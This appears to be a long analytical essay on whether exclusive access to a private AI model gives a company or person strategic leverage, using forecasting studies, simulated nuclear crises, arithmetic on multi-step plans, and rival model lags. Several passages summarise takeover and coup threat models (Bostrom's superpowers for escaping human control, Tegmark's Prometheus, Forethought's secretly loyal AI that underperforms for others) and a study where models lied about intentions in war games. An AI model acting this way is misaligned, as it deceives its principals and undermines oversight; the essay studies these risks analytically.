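Even a separate forecast for each plan can mislead. In an invented example, a company wants to know whether cutting prices would protect its market share. In a weak market, companies that cut prices lose share 70 percent of the time, and companies that hold prices lose it 80 percent of the time. In a strong market, the figures are 10 and 20 percent. Cutting prices therefore reduces the risk by 10 percentage points in both markets. But companies mostly cut prices when the market is weak. If 90 percent of price cuts happen in weak markets,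 compared with 20 percent of decisions to hold prices, then companies that cut prices lose share 64 percent of the time and the others only 32 percent. A forecaster who reports those two averages is accurate, but would steer the company away from a price cut that would reduce its risk.

About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if some condition were met. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at this than the best superforecasters. They are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real company or war.

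### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

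| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | With a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude had the best total, but a player with even chances would win at least 8 of 12 games 19 percent of the time. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. The difference could be due to chance or to something else in the scenarios with deadlines, but it suggests that the best strategist in one situation may not be the best in another.

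The models used deception and tried to predict each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved it often went further than announced. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, which led opponents to underestimate it as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, but GPT-5.2 then escalated and won.

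No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full nuclear war happened three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice because the simulation's random accidents escalated GPT-5.2's moves. A model could use nuclear weapons and still count as the winner, so the win rates are weak evidence of whether a government should take a model's advice.

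Payne measured success only against other models. He also describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models responded more aggressively than the experts and were very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. A model that beats other models might therefore do worse against people.

These games do suggest one way exclusive access could help. Anyone can run a public model many times to learn how it reacts to threats, so the holder of a private model can practise against the public models that rivals use for advice. Rivals cannot do the same with the private model. Payne did not test how much such practice would help.

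### Negotiation and business advice

AI has also succeeded against people at bargaining, though in a game with fixed rules. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, a system built for the game, ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

In a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, general models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile groups. The models played for points, so the study does not show which would negotiate the best contract with a supplier.

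*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received an AI adviser based on GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved, and those that had been struggling got worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one might still help some owners more than others.

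### Why strategy is hard to measure

Even forecasting contests, which produce far more data than real strategic decisions, cannot reliably detect a small lead. Metaculus used 99 shared questions in its spring 2026 comparison, and the margin of error implies that scores typically varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. With that much variation, a test would need about 2,600 questions, or about 26 seasons at 99 questions each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point lead.

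A company makes few major decisions, and may wait years to learn whether one was right. Developers can speed up their work on forecasting by giving an AI only old information and asking it about events that have since happened. This can fail if the answers were in the model's training data, as can also happen in tests of trading, but the outcomes of the events are known. For strategy, history records only how an opponent responded to the plan that was tried, not how it would have responded to another.

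A negotiating tactic that works once may fail the next time because the opponent has learned from it. A good record against one opponent is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good record on a fixed test.

### Does strategy matter more than the other arenas?

Better strategy could be worth more than a larger advantage in any one domain because it determines where and when the holder uses its advantages. In the earlier example based on Axelrod's work, waiting for an exceptional month instead of using the secret at the first opportunity made it worth almost five times as much. Britain's decision to share the magnetron with the United States probably did more for the war effort than a somewhat better magnetron would have.

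The size of this advantage depends on how badly the holder would otherwise choose. Suppose a company can use its private model in one of three arenas, where it would earn $50 million, $10 million or $2 million. If it picks at random, it earns about $21 million on average, and perfect advice would more than double that. If its managers instead pick the best arena 70 percent of the time and split their remaining choices equally between the other two, it earns $36.8 million on average. Advice that raises their success rate to 80 percent would then add $4.4 million, less than the $7.4 million the company would gain from a model that instead raised its earnings by 20 percent in every arena.

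The value of an AI's advice also depends on what information it has and whether people will act on it. An AI cannot give sound advice about a merger if nobody has told it about the other company's debts, and Hindustan Times expects people to keep their advantage in collecting information in the real world. Acting on the advice requires someone with authority and people willing to carry it out. By 1700 a good adviser would have told Murano's mirror makers to adopt the French casting process, but the glassblowers and merchants whose support they needed would have refused.

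Even excellent advice loses value when leaders don't follow it or staff don't carry it out properly. If a recommendation raises a plan's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but leaders follow such recommendations half the time and staff carry them out properly four times in five, the average gain is only 4 points.

The holder of a private model can always follow good advice and still lose. Renaissance could profit from a tiny edge because it made so many trades. Suppose a private model gives its holder a 55 percent chance of winning each contest with a rival. Over 1,001 independent contests, the holder is almost certain to win more than half. Over nine, the chance of winning more than half is only 62 percent, and a holder that stakes everything on one contest has a 45 percent chance of losing.

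## How breadth can multiply leverage

A private model's advantage in any one arena is often small or short-lived. Breadth could still make the model very valuable, because a plan that needs success in five arenas benefits from five small advantages at once. The arithmetic is sound, but no public evidence shows a company combining its advantages this way.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers an AI that tries to take control of the world for itself. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help such an AI.

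| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Nearest arena today |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | AI research |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Strategy |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing money, computers and infrastructure | Cyber operations |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | Engineering |
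| Economic productivity | Making money | Finance and ordinary business |

Bostrom argues that an AI could use one superpower to gain others. For example, an AI very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that a very persuasive AI could recruit human researchers to improve it, and that an AI good at hacking or business could raise the money to pay them. AI research is the most direct of these routes because it changes what the AI can do. Hacking and business bring in money, which the AI would still have to spend well, like any other rich buyer.

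Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world, whereas an edge only has to beat the best single rival. No current system is known to come close to Bostrom's standard. AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters, and GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated network within a month.

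The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that the brains of humanity's ancestors grew a great deal without giving them unusual control over the world. One participant in the discussion added that people 20,000 years ago had nearly the same brains as people today but far less power, because they lacked the knowledge and tools later generations built up. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The objection about knowledge and tools is weaker against a company with a private model, which starts with modern versions of both, than against an AI starting from nothing.

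### Exclusive access to several capabilities

Forethought applies a similar argument to the people who control an AI. It worries that a few executives or officials could be the only ones with superhuman help in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. If everyone had the same help, rival groups could keep each other in check.

One of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios shows why it matters that one person has all these capabilities. A head of state uses AI to design winning election campaigns and to find legal grounds for prosecuting opponents. He then has it carry out a cyber attack, blames a foreign country and claims emergency powers. A leader with only the cyber capability could create the emergency but would lack the loyal majority to exploit it.

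Forethought expects several capabilities to arrive at about the same time, because an AI that automates AI research would speed up progress on all of them. But in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought's Davidson expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, where a model's answers can be checked automatically. If Davidson is right, a plan that needs every capability can't go ahead until the last one arrives.

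Davidson also says it is "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thinks the most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the government and the armed forces. The leader would then turn a temporary planning advantage into lasting control of machines that carry out orders. He thinks a coup without such systems would depend on much bolder assumptions about AI, such as automated factories that quickly build powerful weapons.

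Forethought also describes a conversion in the other direction. An AI secretly loyal to one person could do its best work for that person and deliberately do worse for everyone else. That person would then have an edge in every field, even if the whole world used the same model. Forethought says all of these arguments are about AI far more capable than today's.

### The Omega team

The fictional story that opens physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) illustrates a long chain of conversions. The Omegas, a secret team inside a company, have an AI called Prometheus that is at first good at programming AI systems and poor at much else. The team has it improve itself, then sets it to work on small online tasks that people normally do for pay. The money doubles every eight hours until the earnings level off at about $1 million a day.

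The Omegas spend this money on computing power to make animated films, which earn more than $100 million a day within three months. They use the profits to build data centres and to hire engineers, who turn Prometheus's research reports into new products. They also start free news channels. After about two years, when the public trusts the channels, the Omegas use them to change political opinion and get their chosen candidates elected.

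Breadth helps the Omegas mainly by letting them move to another market when they cannot earn more in the current one. The supply of online tasks runs out, much as Medallion ran out of room to invest its profits, and a system that could do only those tasks would have stayed at $1 million a day. The Omegas can also compare markets before entering them. They reject share trading because they expect to earn more from their own products. They reject computer games because a game needs full access to the player's computer, which Prometheus might use to escape. They avoid the rest of the software market for the same reason. Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would eventually escape anyway.

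The story illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it. Tegmark makes every conversion succeed and gives the Omegas no equal competitor during the years they need. Even so, they have to hire scientists, lawyers, journalists and screenwriters, and they need about two years to win the public's trust.

### When a plan needs every step

Suppose a company wants to launch a product. It has to design the product, raise money, win a licence, keep intruders out of its network and persuade people to buy. The plan fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

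p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance that one step succeeds. In this invented example, each chance starts at 0.5.

| Change | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| One step rises to 0.9 | 5.6% |
| All five steps rise to 0.6 | 7.8% |
| All five steps rise to 0.9 | 59% |

A large advantage at one step multiplies the plan's chance of success by 1.8. A small advantage at each of the five steps multiplies it by 1.2 five times, or by about 2.5 in total. A small advantage at every step can therefore help more than a large advantage at one. Even a secret that made one step certain to succeed would raise the plan's chance only to 6.3 percent.

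The result depends on the steps being equally difficult. If four steps each had a 90 percent chance of success and the fifth had a 20 percent chance, the plan would succeed 13 percent of the time. Making the four strong steps certain would increase that to 20 percent, but improving only the weak step to 60 percent would increase it to 39 percent. A single-domain secret therefore helps most when it improves the weakest step.

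The holder's advantage also depends on what rivals can do with public models. Suppose a public model raises everyone's chance of success at each step to 0.6, and a private model raises the holder's to 0.62. The plan's chance of success is then 7.8 percent for a rival and 9.2 percent for the holder. The small advantages still compound, but the holder gains only 1.4 percentage points. The persuasion and coding studies suggest that this comparison is more realistic than one with a rival who has no AI.

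Researchers have not tested a model on a plan that crosses several arenas. The nearest evidence is a long task in one arena, the AI Security Institute's 32-step network, where Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 30 to 60 percent between versions. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate per step would have risen only from about 96.3 to 98.4 percent. The samples are small, but they show how a modest gain in reliability at each step could double the success rate on a long task.

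### When one route is enough

Sometimes a holder has several ways to reach the same goal and needs only one to work. Forethought's routes to a coup, for example, include hacking military AI systems that are already in use and secretly building new ones. A company that wants $100 million could try to earn it by trading, selling software or licensing a patent. With five independent routes, the chance that at least one works is

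1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

| Change | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None (each route has a 0.1 chance) | 41% |
| One route rises to 0.5 | 67% |
| All five routes rise to 0.2 | 67% |
| All five routes rise to 0.5 | 97% |

Breadth helps here too, but a deep edge does much better than it did in the product launch. Raising all five routes by 0.1 is only as good as raising one by 0.4. In the product launch, raising every step by about 0.06 matched raising one by 0.4. The case for breadth over depth is therefore strongest when the holder needs every step to succeed.

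The 97 percent figure also applies only if the holder can try every route. A failed attempt may use up the money for the next one, or alert a rival or the police. A holder who can make only one attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, however many routes are available.

### When one error affects every arena

Both calculations treat successes and failures in different arenas as unrelated, which is doubtful when one model does the work in all of them. If the model is wrong about how a regulator thinks, the same error may appear in the licence application, the sales plan and the advice to investors.

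A simple way to include such errors is to suppose that in a share s of cases all five outcomes are the same, and that in the rest they are independent. If each step or route has a chance p of success, then

all five steps succeed: s × p + (1 − s) × p⁵

at least one route succeeds: s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

| Share of cases with a common outcome | Five steps at 0.6, all needed | Five routes at 0.5, one needed |
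|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 97% |
| Half | 34% | 73% |
| All | 60% | 50% |

Shared errors help a five-step plan that needs every step to succeed, because the failures fall in the same attempts and leave more attempts with none. This holds only if each step's own chance of success stays the same. If the holder needs just one of several routes to work, shared errors are a disadvantage, because the backup routes tend to fail along with the first. A new flaw in the model that made every step less likely to succeed would usually leave the holder worse off in both cases.

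Retrying a failed plan with the same model is another route that shares the original error. A holder could make the routes more independent by using a second company's model for some of them, since different models make different mistakes on benchmarks. Nobody has published a measurement of how often one model's errors in, say, trading coincide with its errors in negotiation. The general factor does not show this, because it describes total scores rather than whether mistakes occur together.

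Shared flaws can also expose the holder to attack. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designed most of a country's military systems, an intruder might need to find only a few flaws to compromise most of those systems. A company that used one model to write all its software would face the same danger on a smaller scale.

### Choosing an arena and moving on

The owner of a general model can look for a domain where rivals are weak, while the owner of a single-domain secret has to compete wherever the secret applies. If each of five domains independently has a 30 percent chance of having weak rivals, the owner of a general model has an 83 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

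Some evidence suggests that a developer with broad capabilities can gain leverage by finding areas where it leads or where defenses are weak. In late 2026 different models led on different tests, so a developer could be ahead in one area without being ahead overall. Old software that nobody updates also remains an easy target. But an area may be poorly defended because it contains little worth winning, and a developer that knows of flaws in old software may have no lawful use for them.

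A general model also gives its owner somewhere to go when a rival finds a countermeasure. If French casting had made a general model's mirror designs worthless, the owner could have turned to cannon or clocks. Murano's craftsmen could move only to small mirrors and beads. Suppose rivals need C months to counter the model in each of K arenas, and M months to build an equally good model. If the owner uses the arenas one after another and switches immediately, the total advantage lasts

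K × C months or M months, whichever is shorter

If the owner of a general-purpose model moves through five arenas in turn, and countermeasures end its advantage in each after three months, it could stay ahead for 15 months, compared with three for the owner of a single-domain secret. But an equally good rival model can end the advantage in every arena, so if one appears after six months, the owner has time for only two arenas. Recent leads in cyber operations lasted between a few weeks and several months, which would leave little time to switch arenas.

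Moving also takes time. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion points out that an AI cannot learn everything from books. It would also need to learn from trial and error and from confidential information that companies and governments share only as trust grows. A competing project could catch up during the delay.

In the same discussion, one person argued that if a single AI began to dominate the stock market, the authorities would close the market or make buyers appear in person. The AI's owner would still be free to work in other arenas, but some countermeasures cover every arena. A government can act against the model itself, as the United States did with its export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No public account describes a developer moving a private model from one arena to the next to escape countermeasures, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

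### Sharing the cost

A general model can be worth building even if it could not earn back its cost in any single arena. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each arena costs another $20 million. The owner would have to earn $1.02 billion to break even in one arena, but only an average of $220 million in each of five. If specialists could build equally good systems for $150 million each, covering the five arenas would cost them $750 million in total, compared with $1.1 billion for the general model. The general model would then pay off only if it were better than theirs or served more arenas.

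This mechanism is the best supported, because AI companies already sell one model to programmers, lawyers and scientists. Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. But this evidence comes from companies that sell their models, and a company that keeps its model private has to recover the whole cost from its own use.

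### Fewer specialists to hire

Robert Mercer needed other people to run political campaigns, but the owner of a general model could have it do some of that work. This would matter most when the exclusivity window is short. If the window lasts six months and hiring a team takes four, the owner has two months to use the advantage. If the model cuts the delay to one month, the owner has five months, and the leverage is 2.5 times as large.

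Hiring fewer people also makes a secret easier to keep. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas have to deceive thousands of employees about the source of their films and inventions. Forethought is mainly concerned that an AI might obey an illegal order that the soldiers, officials and engineers it replaced could have refused or reported.

Existing models can speed up some specialised work, as the 11-day port of Bun showed. But the AI adviser tested in Kenya did not raise business owners' average profits, so advice alone may not replace experience. Work in the new arena may not require a secret model either. If a public model can write competent campaign letters, a trader with no private AI can save the same time by using it. Exclusive access speeds up conversion only where the private model can do specialised work that public models still do badly.

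### Using AI research to extend a lead

A lead in AI research could bring advantages in every other area, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it could transform technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the AI total rivals the human total, according to the paper, the world could make a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Progress would be faster in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

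Faster research can increase a leading company's advantage without making its lead last longer. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and both speed up by the same amount when they reach the same level of AI. The follower will still reach each level three months later, but if research has doubled in pace, those three months contain six months' worth of progress at the old rate. In the earlier example of two models with opposite strengths, a lead of about six months was enough to make one model better than the other even at its weakest subject. At double the pace, a three-month lead could have the same effect.

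No published measurement shows that this has happened, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress.

To lengthen the window, the leader needs something that the follower cannot get by reaching the same level later. Forethought suggests that the leader could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their work. Breadth could help with all three, since trading profits could pay for chips, persuasive skill could help with lobbying, and cyber skill could be used for sabotage. AI companies already run a simpler, lawful version of this cycle when they sell access to their models and spend the revenue on computing power to train better ones. A company that kept its best model private would have to earn enough from using it to replace those sales, or it could fall behind a rival that sold access and bought more chips.

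## How breadth can dilute leverage

A company that uses one private model in five arenas has to divide its computers and its managers' attention among them. It also faces five sets of rivals and needs five sets of complements. If its lead is small, these burdens can cancel everything it gains from breadth.

### One computing budget, several arenas

A developer trains a model once and can copy it as often as it likes, so using it in more arenas raises the cost of running it but not the cost of training it. A chip used to read company accounts for a trading desk can't look for software flaws at the same time, and spare chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. A developer that uses its chips privately therefore gives up sales.

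Suppose the edge in an arena grows with the square root of the computing spent there, so that each extra chip helps less than the one before. If the whole budget gives an edge of 1 in a single arena, splitting it equally among k arenas gives

edge in each arena = 1 / √k

summed edge = √k

Spreading a budget across five arenas gives a total edge 2.24 times as large as concentrating it in one, but the edge in each arena is only 45 percent as large. Spreading the budget is useful where a slightly better competitor earns slightly more, as in selling software.

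It can lose badly where only the best competitor wins, as in a race for a patent. Measure everyone against a company that uses only public tools, and suppose each arena has a specialist whose own methods put it 0.6 ahead of that company. A holder that concentrates is 1 ahead and wins one arena. A holder that spreads its budget is 0.45 ahead in all five and wins none. If a is the lead the holder would have by concentrating, and s is each specialist's lead, the holder can win only if

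number of arenas < (a / s)²

Here the limit is 2.8, so the holder can win two arenas. If its concentrated lead were 1.5, the limit would be 6.25 and it could win all five. Spreading is therefore a problem mainly for a holder with a modest lead.

Specialists may also have private data, such as a trading firm's cleaned price records or an insurer's claims. Suppose this data doubles what a specialist gets from its computing. Under the square-root rule, a rival without the data needs four times as much computing to match it, so a holder that splits its budget five ways needs 20 times the specialist's budget. The specialist can also rent a public model and use it on its own records. Private data matters much less in mathematics or open-source software, where nearly everything a newcomer needs is public. In other fields, a holder can sometimes buy the data or find a partner that has it.

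The computing limit hardly matters for cheap tasks, such as the Bun port or the 10 mathematics problems that Astra solved. An AI company could easily afford many such projects. AI research puts more pressure on the supply of chips, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. A developer that moves many chips from research to trading may slow the work that keeps its model ahead.

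### The step that a better model cannot improve

In the original five-step example, the model could improve every step. Suppose instead that it raises four steps to a 0.9 chance of success, while the fifth, a legal approval, stays at 0.05. The plan then succeeds

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 3.3 percent of the time

Even a model that made the other four steps certain would raise this only to 5 percent.

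The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on how well workers do every task, and a firm can't make up for one bad worker by hiring several more like him. Good work on one task is therefore worth more when workers do the other tasks well.

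This gives whoever controls the weak step a stronger bargaining position. Suppose success is worth $100 million, and the weak step is access to another company's factory instead of a legal approval. The factory's owner can guarantee that step.

| Chance of each of the other four steps | Plan's value with the factory step at 0.05 | Plan's value with the factory step certain | Most the holder would pay |
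|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.3 million | $6.3 million | $5.9 million |
| 0.9 | $3.3 million | $65.6 million | $62.3 million |

The private model has improved the other steps, which makes the factory's help worth more than 10 times as much, and the factory's owner can demand a large part of the increase. Teece's innovators face the same problem when someone else owns a specialised asset they need. A company that enters more fields will meet more such owners, as well as regulators whose approval it can't buy.

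A step that is likely to fail matters less if the holder can retry it. If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. Cheap experiments can be repeated this way, but repeated applications for the same licence will probably get the same answer. The holder can also choose plans that need no approval or factory, and a general model makes such plans easier to find. But the holder is then using the model in fewer areas than its abilities would suggest.

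### Electricity and military power

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed warfare between the late 19th century and the Second World War. They chose electricity because historians agree that it was a general-purpose technology. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and firing guns, and factories used it to make more weapons.

Industrial dynamos, which generate electricity, appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. A factory that simply replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work. Similarly, the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority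 on board.

People also could not predict which uses would matter. Popular writers expected deadly electric rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A company choosing where to use a private model may make similar mistakes.

Some scholars argue that general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between strong and weak armies because civilian firms spread them quickly. Ding and Dafoe disagree, citing the military use of electricity. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, a pioneering use of electronic warfare, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported important parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could intercept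 detailed Russian orders. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, excelled at radio intelligence in the same war.

General backwardness might explain Russia's failure, so Ding and Dafoe also compared Russian and British submarines, a narrower technology. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German engines and two countries are a small sample.

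Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that Thomas Edison got rich, but his lead in electricity gave neither him nor his country lasting power over others. If private AI follows the same pattern, its owner may do well in a few applications, as Russia did with mines, while the larger gains go to whoever has the most trained people and suppliers.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s, though they accept that adoption may be getting faster. The comparison is weaker for a software company that uses its own model, because it has no factories to rebuild and its staff already know the technology.

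### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that an AI system affects the world only when people deploy it, which requires building products, learning to use them and changing organisations and laws. Many of the limits on its effects lie outside the system, so better models would not remove them, even if they could improve themselves. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

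They also expect a much better model to add little in some arenas. In their view, trained teams of people with simple computer tools can already forecast elections nearly as accurately as anyone could. The near-tie between bots and professional forecasters in summer 2026 is consistent with this view, but also with bots improving steadily and soon passing people.

AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay it criticises, would answer that many people can use AI without using it much. Their essay points out that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of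 working hours.

The critics note that AI companies themselves face little regulation and already use their newest models. AI Futures Project expects these companies to automate AI research, reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and then use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The AI would then supply its own complements. No current system has shown that it can do this, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that factories and robots would be harder to supply.

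Leverage depends on who else has to adopt the technology. A holder that trades shares or improves its own software needs few people outside the company to change what they do, while one that wants to sell a drug needs doctors, regulators and manufacturers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, noting that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, which is slow. Their argument therefore applies more to lawful commercial leverage than to cyber attacks.

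### How close the rivals are

A private model gives little leverage if rivals can soon use something almost as good. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from 3 to 10 months.

| What researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, estimate from October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
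| Cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Tests with public questions, 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions, 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

*How far behind are open models?* used about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. For each comparison, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open model to do so. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores that DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later.

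The longer lag on private questions suggests that open models' developers had trained on public test questions or similar ones. Private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new problems, but they may exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse, and some closed developers may have had access to supposedly private questions. The lag also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

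The leading companies' models are close in general capability. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 155.1 and 159.4. They came out within about two months of each other, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than most of the gaps between scores.

Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, conclude that models are "basically commodities", arguing that the best ones behave much alike and lose their value within months as newer ones appear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. But they put that revenue at more than $65 billion a year, and customers would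 hardly pay so much if the free models served them just as well.

None of these estimates measures a company's internal models. If a developer's private model is three months ahead of the one it sells, its customers are three months behind, and people who use only open models may be seven months or more behind. A rival developer has its own internal models and may not be behind at all.

A short lead hurts a broad strategy more than a narrow one because entering each arena takes time. For example, a company that can prepare for one new arena a month, and stays active in each arena it has entered, would be active in only three arenas after three months.

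| Length of lead | Productive months in one arena | Total productive months across five arenas |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 | 45 |
| 4 months | 3 | 6 |

Cutting the lead to a third of its original length reduces the narrow strategy's productive time by 73 percent and the broad strategy's by 87 percent. A company that can enter all five arenas at once avoids this extra loss.

Rivals would matter less if a lead in AI grew on its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so that even a small initial gap becomes impossible to close. The paper quotes an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch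 up in later cycles. So far the evidence for this is weak. Open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind since early 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were level on a general index in September 2026. No company has reported a fully automated research programme, so automated research could still change this.

### Exposure through wide use

A company that uses a secret model in more arenas creates more witnesses, leaves more traces and gives more opponents a reason to investigate. Suppose each arena carries a 5 percent chance of exposure every month. A secret used in one arena has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year and lasts 20 months on average. A secret used in five arenas has less than a 5 percent chance of lasting a year and lasts 4.4 months on average.

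If exposure in one arena ends the advantage in all of them, the company gets about 22 arena-months of use from five arenas, compared with 20 from one, so it uses up the secret much faster for almost no extra benefit. But if a rival will have an equal model in six months anyway, the company gets about 17 arena-months from five arenas before then, compared with about 5 from one. The risk of exposure is therefore a stronger argument against breadth when the company would otherwise have a long lead.

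Success in several arenas can also reveal a secret that success in one would not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a company has a much better private model, and that each surprising success is twice as likely if the company has one. One success raises the observer's estimate to 2 percent, and five independent successes raise it to 24 percent. Once someone confirms the secret in one arena, opponents in the others know what to look for. In Axelrod's model, this means the holder needs a larger gain to justify the risk of using the secret.

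People inside the company can also expose a secret model, as the leaks to Mills about unreleased models showed. A company that used such a model for trading, lobbying and drug design would have to tell more of its staff about it. Its opponents could also respond to the company as a whole. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's examples of government control over AI include Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Such a measure can affect a company's business in several arenas.

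Exposure does little harm to an advantage that never depended on secrecy. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview publicly but restricted access to it. A model is also easier to keep secret when its work looks ordinary, such as drafting contracts or fixing code. As more companies use public models for the same jobs, fast and competent work becomes weaker evidence that someone is using a secret model. A bank regulator, a software company and an election official may each see something odd without sharing what they saw.

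## What a company, an executive and an employee can each do with the same model

An AI company, its chief executive and one of its engineers can all use the same private model but get very different amounts of leverage from it. The company owns the resources that turn the model's answers into money or influence. The chief executive directs those resources, mostly for the company's purposes. The engineer may have few resources beyond a salary and access to the model.

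| | Company | Chief executive | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Owns or rents it | Decides which projects get it | An allowance for assigned work |
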